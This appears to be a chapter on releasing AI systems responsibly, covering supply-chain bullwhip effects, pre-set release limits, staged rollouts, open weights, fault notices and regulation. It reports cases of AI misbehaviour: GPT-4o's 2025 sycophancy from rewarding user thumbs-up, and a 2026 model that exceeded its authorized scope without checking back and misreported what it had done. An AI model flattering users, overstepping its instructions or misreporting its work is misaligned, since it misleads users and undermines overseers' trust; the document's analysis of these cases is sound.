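Suppose the clinic's app leads doctors to prescribe one antibiotic more often, so that a pharmacy's sales rise from 100 to 110 packs a week. The pharmacy forecasts that next week's sales will equal this week's, and keeps one week's sales in stock. It therefore orders 110 packs to replace what it sold and 10 more to increase its stock. The wholesaler sees an order for 120 packs and uses the same rule, as does the manufacturer:

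| Week | Patients buy | Pharmacy orders | Wholesaler orders | Manufacturer produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Patients bought 10 percent more, but the manufacturer increased production by 80 percent and then cut it to below the original level. If everyone keeps n weeks' stock and the chain has k stages, the first jump is

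(1 + n)^k × the change in sales

With two weeks' stock instead of one, the manufacturer's first jump would be 270 packs instead of 80. Shortages make the swings worse. A pharmacy that expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice what it needs, and the manufacturer may mistake those orders for real demand.

A system that reacts quickly to new sales data can also increase the swings. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied a shop that forecasts demand by averaging its last p periods of sales and waits L periods for a delivery. If sales vary at random around a stable average, then

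variance of orders / variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a two-week wait, averaging over 12 weeks makes the variance of orders at least 1.4 times that of sales, and averaging over four weeks makes it at least 2.5 times. A developer that tests only how fast its system detects a new trend might choose the four-week version and create larger swings in the orders the wholesaler receives.

People are also bad at deciding how much stock to order. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), Sterman had teams play the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another and pay for both excess stock and unfilled orders. The teams' costs averaged about ten times the lowest possible.

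Language-model agents can do better under suitable conditions. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, had agents play a version of the same game. Agents with capable models, spending limits and carefully chosen shared data had lower costs than teams of students. The results depended heavily on these choices, so a company cannot assume its own agents would do as well. The game also leaves out much of real trade, including suppliers that go bankrupt and buyers that place false orders.

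When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a computing budget, separate agents had more trouble than agents with a common goal. Agents that work for different companies may have similar trouble. The experiment did not involve ordering goods, but companies in a supply chain also compete for limited supplies while knowing only part of what the others know.

The maker of an ordering system can test for the bullwhip effect by simulating a whole supply chain. It replays past sales with its system at one stage and then at every stage, and compares the variance of orders with that of sales. It should repeat the test with a sudden shortage. A system that improves one pharmacy's stock but makes the wholesaler's orders three times as variable would pass a test of the pharmacy alone.

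### Whose job is it to test for market effects?

One view is that developers are not responsible for testing for effects on a whole market. No AI developer sets the price of memory or decides how many employers buy the same screening system. Competitors do not share their order books, and competition law limits what they may tell one another. Some effects are also a normal part of trade, as when a better product takes customers from its rivals, and few people would ask its maker to prevent that.

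On this view, governments should study market effects because they can collect data from many companies. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, as separate from misuse and malfunctions. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* argues that companies that supply general-purpose models have limited ability to foresee how others will change and use them. It also argues against overburdening smaller firms.

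The opposing view is that a developer should test for effects it can foresee, including effects on people who never chose its product. The developer often has information that nobody else has. For example, Anthropic knew before the maintainers did how many possible flaws its models had found. A large developer may also have great power over others. Hopkins and colleagues warn that AI supply chains may concentrate market power in a few upstream companies, whose decisions affect everyone further down the chain. Leaving all the testing to governments would mean waiting until an effect is large enough to appear in national statistics.

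The case for making the developer responsible is strongest when its own release would cause most of the effect, it can identify the people affected, and a small trial could measure the harm. A program that sends thousands of flaw reports to maintainers meets all three conditions. A coding model that invents package names mostly meets them, because the developer can measure the invented names even if it does not know who will install them. The conditions do not hold for phone prices, where the most a single developer can reasonably do is publish its expected demand. Shared errors are an intermediate case. A developer can compare its model with competitors' models that it can buy access to, but only a regulator or a group of customers could track one applicant across many employers.

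The same paper on fairness notes that outsiders can assess effects on society only if companies disclose where and how they use their systems. Investigating these effects need not be expensive for a small firm. In a few days, the clinic's app developer could ask three specialists how many more referrals they could take, ask a pharmacy how it forecasts demand, and find out which insurers read the clinic's files automatically.

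## Deciding on release, limiting exposure and correcting harm

Once the app developer has its test results and has learned from specialists, pharmacies and insurers what they can cope with, it has to decide whether to release the app and to whom. It should write down most of that decision before the results arrive, because a team that has spent a year on a product can easily find reasons to dismiss one bad score, especially close to launch.

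### Limits set before the results

A written release decision needs to compare the results with limits set in advance and list what nobody tested. It also needs to state who gets the system first and name someone who can stop the release. Suppose the app developer had set three limits before checking its fine-tuned model:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that omit or invent an allergy | At most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,700, just enough to support the claim |
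| Ordinary requests refused | At most 2% | 0.8% |
| Rise in improper requests carried out, compared with the original model | At most 1 percentage point | 1.3 points, give or take 1.1 |

The result for improper requests is inconclusive. The true rise could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.4 points, so the app may or may not meet the limit. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what to do when a test is inconclusive. Requiring proof of safety before release gives it a reason to test thoroughly, because a small test has a wide margin of error, whereas requiring proof of danger to stop a release lets it pass by testing as little as possible. If the true rise is half a point, the developer would need roughly 4,600 requests instead of 1,000 to show that the app meets the limit.

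In August 2026, OpenAI took precautions over its upcoming Astra model without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests, the company "cannot rule out" that the model's hacking abilities were "critical". OpenAI therefore expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

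The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Since the executives who can reject the advice are also responsible for the company's growth, the value of this oversight depends heavily on the committee's independence.

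Limits also go out of date. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. A company may need to tighten its limits when it learns of a new danger. Loosening them is harder to justify, because a limit doesn't restrain a company that can move it after a bad result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows for changes if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed and to announce any change publicly.

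The app's list of untested harms includes a specialist overlooking the one important line and a relative's illness being recorded in someone else's file. Next to each, the developer can write a way to limit the harm until a test exists, such as a one-page maximum for notes. Someone needs the authority to stop the release without calling a meeting, and a deputy to cover weekends, since OpenAI needed someone on a Sunday night in April 2025.

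### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI had set no limit for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it.

OpenAI usually tested many small changes to a model's training separately and then combined them into one update. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for replies that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

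This looks like the compositional failures that Zhang and colleagues found in self-improving agents, except that the components were training changes. But OpenAI did not report which changes were needed to cause the problem. To find out, it would have had to train versions of the model with different combinations of those changes.

Before OpenAI launched the model, the automated evaluations and small user trial showed no problems, and only some expert testers felt that something was off. During the hands-on testing, some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included none of that work. OpenAI relied on the good test results despite the testers' vague unease,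 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery can raise the score. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The update reached everyone quickly:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
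|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving; late that night, changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had given the update to 1 percent of them and waited four days, it would have exposed at most about 5 million people. But a slower rollout would have helped only if OpenAI had been looking for the right signs, since its small trial had already gone well.

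OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Flattery can do far more damage when someone asks whether to leave a marriage than when they ask about a spreadsheet. OpenAI had tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had paid less attention to the much wider range of personal questions where bad advice sounds kind.

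The company promised several changes:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems would be able to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgment and user trials looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
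- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Most of these changes address the actual failure, but the alpha phase may not help much because people who volunteer to try unfinished software probably differ from people who ask a chatbot about their marriage.

### The release that OpenAI canceled

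Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision, confirming on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior.

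According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, falling short on staying within its authorized scope and accurately reporting what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

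This time OpenAI had tests that measured the problem, and it treated deception as a reason not to launch, as it had promised in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how strictly it applied its rules, because the reports don't identify the two evaluations or give the scores that would have been acceptable. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, and might have decided differently without it. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and a White House meeting on AI was due the next day. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model.

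Comparing a new model with its predecessor is convenient, but it can hide a slow decline. If a rule allows each release to be one percentage point worse than the last, the model ten releases later can be ten points worse than the original. A developer should therefore also compare each release with a fixed baseline.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, successively larger groups get access, and the developer checks the results before each enlargement. Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out. Suppose the app developer is worried about wrong allergies that remain in a note after the doctor has checked it. At 3,000 visits a month per clinic, the release might go like this:

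| Stage | Clinics | Length | Notes | Failure rate it would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 month | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 months | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

By the rule of three, a stage has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure if the true failure rate is the one in the last column. An app that fails once in 1,000 notes would produce about three wrong notes in stage 1, and the developer would stop there. If the developer released the same app to 2,000 clinics at once, it would produce about 6,000 wrong notes in its first month.

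The developer can also use the results so far to decide how fast to expand. After n notes without a failure, a next stage of N notes should produce on average no more than about

3N / n

failures. If the next stage is ten times as large as all the use so far, the limit is about 30 failures. A developer that can accept only six has to keep the next stage to twice the use so far. It would then need six more stages after the first 3,000 notes to pass a total of a million, compared with three if each stage were ten times as large.

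Stopping at the first failure would often halt a good product. An app that fails once in 100,000 notes, a tenth of the failure rate stage 2 allows, would still have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 notes. If the developer allows one failure and extends the stage to 47,000 notes, the protection against a bad app stays the same, and the good app's chance of being stopped falls to about 8 percent.

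These calculations assume that somebody notices the failures. A specialist may not read a note until six months after the visit, long after stage 3 has ended, so the developer can't rely on complaints alone. It could compare each new note with the allergy list the patient filled in and ask a person to check any differences. Like an imperfect grader, this check would miss some errors, so each stage would need more notes.

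The first clinics also have to resemble the later ones. Clinics that volunteer are likely to have enthusiastic doctors who read every draft. To learn how the app performs with reluctant or hurried doctors, the developer can list all the clinics that want the app and choose the early ones at random. The retesting triggers apply if use later grows past 50 clinics or spreads to new kinds of patients.

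Some staged releases start with trusted customers to lower the risk of misuse and give defenders time to prepare. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. If trusted customers do no harm, that is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe, because less trustworthy customers may act differently.

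### Releases that nobody can undo

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o within days because the model ran on its own servers. A company that hosts a model can change the model's instructions within hours, restore an older version or close a user's account. A company that releases an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as quoted by AI News.

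An open-weight model therefore needs stricter limits, but its developer can still release it in stages by hosting it first. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. That is long enough to reveal common faults but not much else, and people who want to modify the model can't start until they have the weights.

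Another option is to remove a dangerous ability before release. Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of the model's training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, undoing about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 percent. The model failed twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

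One likely reason the effect was so small is that breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that programs well can work out a good deal about attacks without having read about them. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on the removed material. Moonshot could have tested how much protection the removal gives by doing this fine-tuning itself before publishing the weights and measuring how much training it took to bring the score back to 90 percent. If a few hours of training were enough, removal would mostly stop people who would not have made much effort.

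An app developer that downloads an open-weight model has the advantage that no supplier can change the model overnight or switch it off. If the developer fine-tunes a supplier's hosted model instead, the fine-tuned model stays on the supplier's servers, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* explains. The supplier can then correct a fault for all its customers at once, but withdrawing the model would also leave the clinic without its app. The app developer should keep an older version that it has already tested, preferably with a second supplier, and practice switching to it.

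### Who notices a fault

After release, the evidence of a fault is spread among organizations that may not know of one another. For the clinic's app, it might be divided like this:

| Party | Records it holds | Complaints it hears | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and replies, if its contracts allow it to keep them | Reports from app developers | The model |
| Filter supplier | The text it checked | Almost none | The filter's rules |
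| App developer | Drafts and the version of each component | Calls from clinics | Instructions, suppliers, who has access |
| Clinic | Final notes and doctors' corrections | Patients and doctors | Whether to use the app |
| Specialist | The notes they receive | Their own patients | Nothing in the app |

A rare fault can look like bad luck to everyone who sees it. If the app garbles a drug name in one note in 50,000, a single clinic will see this about once every 17 months and will probably blame the doctor. Across 50 clinics it happens about three times a month, and the app developer can see a pattern if all the clinics report it. The model developer might see the same pattern in several unrelated apps. Clinics therefore need to report faults to the app developer, and the app developer needs to pass them on to the model developer, even when a case seems trivial to them.

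*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes common obstacles to correcting harm. A company can blame its supplier's update, while the supplier blames the way the company built the model into its product. People who have been harmed may go from one support desk to another without finding anyone who can help. There is no standard way to trace a fault across all the organizations involved. As a simple remedy, the clinic could print the app's version and a contact address at the bottom of every note, so that a specialist who has never heard of the app developer can report a mistake.

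Privacy limits what the parties can share. The clinic can't send recordings of patients to the model developer, but it can make up a similar visit that produces the same error and send that.

Warnings have to travel in the other direction. Suppose the model developer discovers that an update it ran from Monday to Friday sometimes dropped the second of two allergies. The notice might reach patients in five steps:

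1. The model developer tells every customer which version was at fault, on which dates, what it did wrong, how to reproduce the error and whether a safe version is available.
2. The app developer switches to the safe version and searches its records for notes that the faulty version wrote.
3. It sends each clinic a list of the patients affected.
4. The clinics check those notes against the recordings and correct the files.
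5. They tell the patients, and anyone who has already received a wrong note, such as a specialist or an insurer.

The amount of work in steps 2 to 4 depends on what the app developer recorded. At 5,000 notes a day, the faulty version wrote 25,000 notes. If the records show the model version and whether a patient mentioned more than one allergy, the clinics may have to check only 2,000 notes, which takes about 17 hours at half a minute each. If the app developer did not record versions and knows only that the fault arose in the past two months, the clinics will have to check 300,000 notes, which takes 2,500 hours.

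Speed matters as much as good records. The expected number of failures before a faulty system is gone is

failure rate × uses per day × days until withdrawal is complete

If a fault affects one note in 1,000 and the system processes 5,000 notes a day, it causes 25 failures in five days and 300 in 60. That time includes noticing the fault, deciding what to do and switching versions. A developer that can't make the model more reliable may still be able to halve the harm by noticing faults twice as fast. Developers also have to notify affected people who aren't customers, as Anthropic found when its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who heard about it only two months later.

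A fault deserves a notice even if it has not yet hurt anyone. The AI incident database kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) classifies OpenAI's delay as a hazard because the planned release could have caused harm. Such a broad definition may fill a database with events that need no action. A better test for a fault notice is whether a customer would do anything differently after reading it.

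### Disclosing who uses which model

A supplier can warn only the customers it knows about. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* recommends that companies supplying general-purpose models disclose whom they serve. It also recommends that they study how their development decisions affect fairness, or at least reveal enough for outside researchers to do so. Under its recommendations, companies that build products on the models would disclose information about their users and how they personalize the product. These companies would also do more of the testing, since they are closer to the people affected.

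With such a record, a hospital that learns of a fault in one model could check which of its products depend on that model. A regulator could see whether most employers in a city use the same model to screen applicants. The paper also argues that having to disclose can itself improve behavior, and cites audits whose publication led companies or police forces to change or suspend a system.

Companies have reasons to object to publishing their customer lists. A list of customers is valuable to competitors, and a list of hospitals that run a faulty model would be useful to attackers. The paper warns that transparency can cause harm when it exposes sensitive information, and that it does not guarantee that anyone will act. Most of the benefit would remain if suppliers gave a confidential list to a regulator, which could pass on urgent warnings. Developers of open-weight models, who have no such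 list, could offer a mailing list for fault notices and ask people who publish modified versions to name the original.

### Stopping, fixing and compensating

Knowing about a fault does not help the people it has already harmed. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues distinguish four responses:

- **Recourse** stops the harm, whether the responsible party or the harmed party does so.
- **Repair** corrects the harm and aims to return the harmed party to its earlier state.
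- **Reparation** compensates for the harm.
- **Prevention** acts before the harm occurs.

Restoring the old GPT-4o was recourse. It did not repair anything for a person who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI does not mention compensation in either of its two accounts. OpenAI's changes to its release process were prevention. If the clinic's app adds a made-up allergy to a patient's note, switching the app off is recourse, correcting every copy of the note is repair, and paying a patient who received a worse drug as a result is reparation.

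Any of this happens only if the response is technically, legally and financially achievable, and if the parties agree to it or face enough pressure to accept it. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital. One company's software transcribes doctors' visits into patient records, and another company's model reads the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis model then underestimates some patients' risk, and several hospitals decline to renew their contracts with its maker. The maker may not know that the transcription company exists, and the transcription company may never learn that its update caused the problem.

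What the hospital can do depends on who owns the parts:

| Ownership | What becomes easier | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns the whole chain | Repair, because the company controls every part | Switching to a rival; getting the company to admit fault or pay |
| One company owns all the models, but the records system is independent | Spotting a harmful update, because the records company sees its effects | Dropping one faulty model if the company sells them as a bundle |
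| Many independent companies | Switching suppliers; getting discounts or refunds | Finding out which company caused the harm |

Switching suppliers may not solve the problem even in an open market, because the hospital's new sepsis model would make similar mistakes if it read the same faulty transcripts. The case is hypothetical, and the paper has no data on how often harmed people get each kind of response. But it does show what to put in a contract. The clinic could require the app developer to restore the previous version within a day, pay for correcting the notes, and put the same terms in its own supplier contracts. A small app developer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large model developer. It then carries the risk itself and should buy insurance or choose another model.

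### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for finished systems. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by red teaming, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of general-purpose models must tell downstream developers what the models can and cannot do, though some open-source models are exempt.

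For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act will require testing before sale against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Organizations that use these systems must keep logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident to the authorities. If the provider finds that a system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable or withdraw the system and inform the organizations using it. But an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the clinic's app does not count as high-risk, the clinic will get a fault notice only if its contract requires one.

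California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to summarize their assessments when they release a new model, but it does not prescribe particular tests. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Downstream developers get only what the original developer publishes, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI published a governance framework in response to the law, and that the framework also refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

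At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments come from an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and until they appear, nobody can say how much the auditors will have to check.

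None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the GPT-4o update. California's law covers catastrophic risks, and the EU defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that gives millions of people slightly worse advice about their lives may do more damage in total than a single reportable incident, but it would be hard to prove that it seriously harmed any one person.

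### Delay or early release

Stricter tests have a cost, because people who would benefit from a system have to wait for it. An extra round of tests is worthwhile if

q × H > B × T

Here q is the chance that the tests find a fault the developer would otherwise miss, H is the harm that fault would cause, B is the system's benefit per month and T is the delay in months. Suppose the app's more complete notes would prevent two serious errors in care a month, and extra tests have a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would cause 30 such errors. The tests would then prevent three errors on average. That justifies a delay of one month, during which two errors would go unprevented, but not a delay of two months, when the number would be four.

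If the first stage of a staged release would limit the fault to three errors, the extra tests prevent only 0.3 errors on average, and even a one-month delay does more harm than good. Once open weights are released, nothing limits H in this way, so the case for longer testing is much stronger.

Supporters of early release also argue that some problems appear only in use. OpenAI took this view after the GPT-4o episode, at least for subtle problems such as changes in tone. Delay can also send customers to a less careful competitor. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in 2025, rivals such as Moonshot were releasing powerful ones. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this could put the two companies on different release schedules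 as both prepare to sell shares to the public.

A weakness of the argument from competition is that every developer can use it. If each loosens its limits because the others might, all end up with weaker tests and none gains an advantage. This is one reason to prefer common rules, or the industry-wide slowdown that Altman and other executives have called for.

A more basic objection to early release is that the people who take the risk are often not the ones who benefit. The people who got the flattering version of GPT-4o had not agreed to test it, and OpenAI had not announced the update. The clinic's patients can ask their doctor to take notes by hand, but the specialist has no such choice. The formula adds up benefits and harms as if they all fell on the same people, and a developer that estimates the numbers itself has reason to overstate B. If developers had to compensate everyone their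 products harmed, they would estimate H more carefully, and some would choose the longer tests even if no rule required them.
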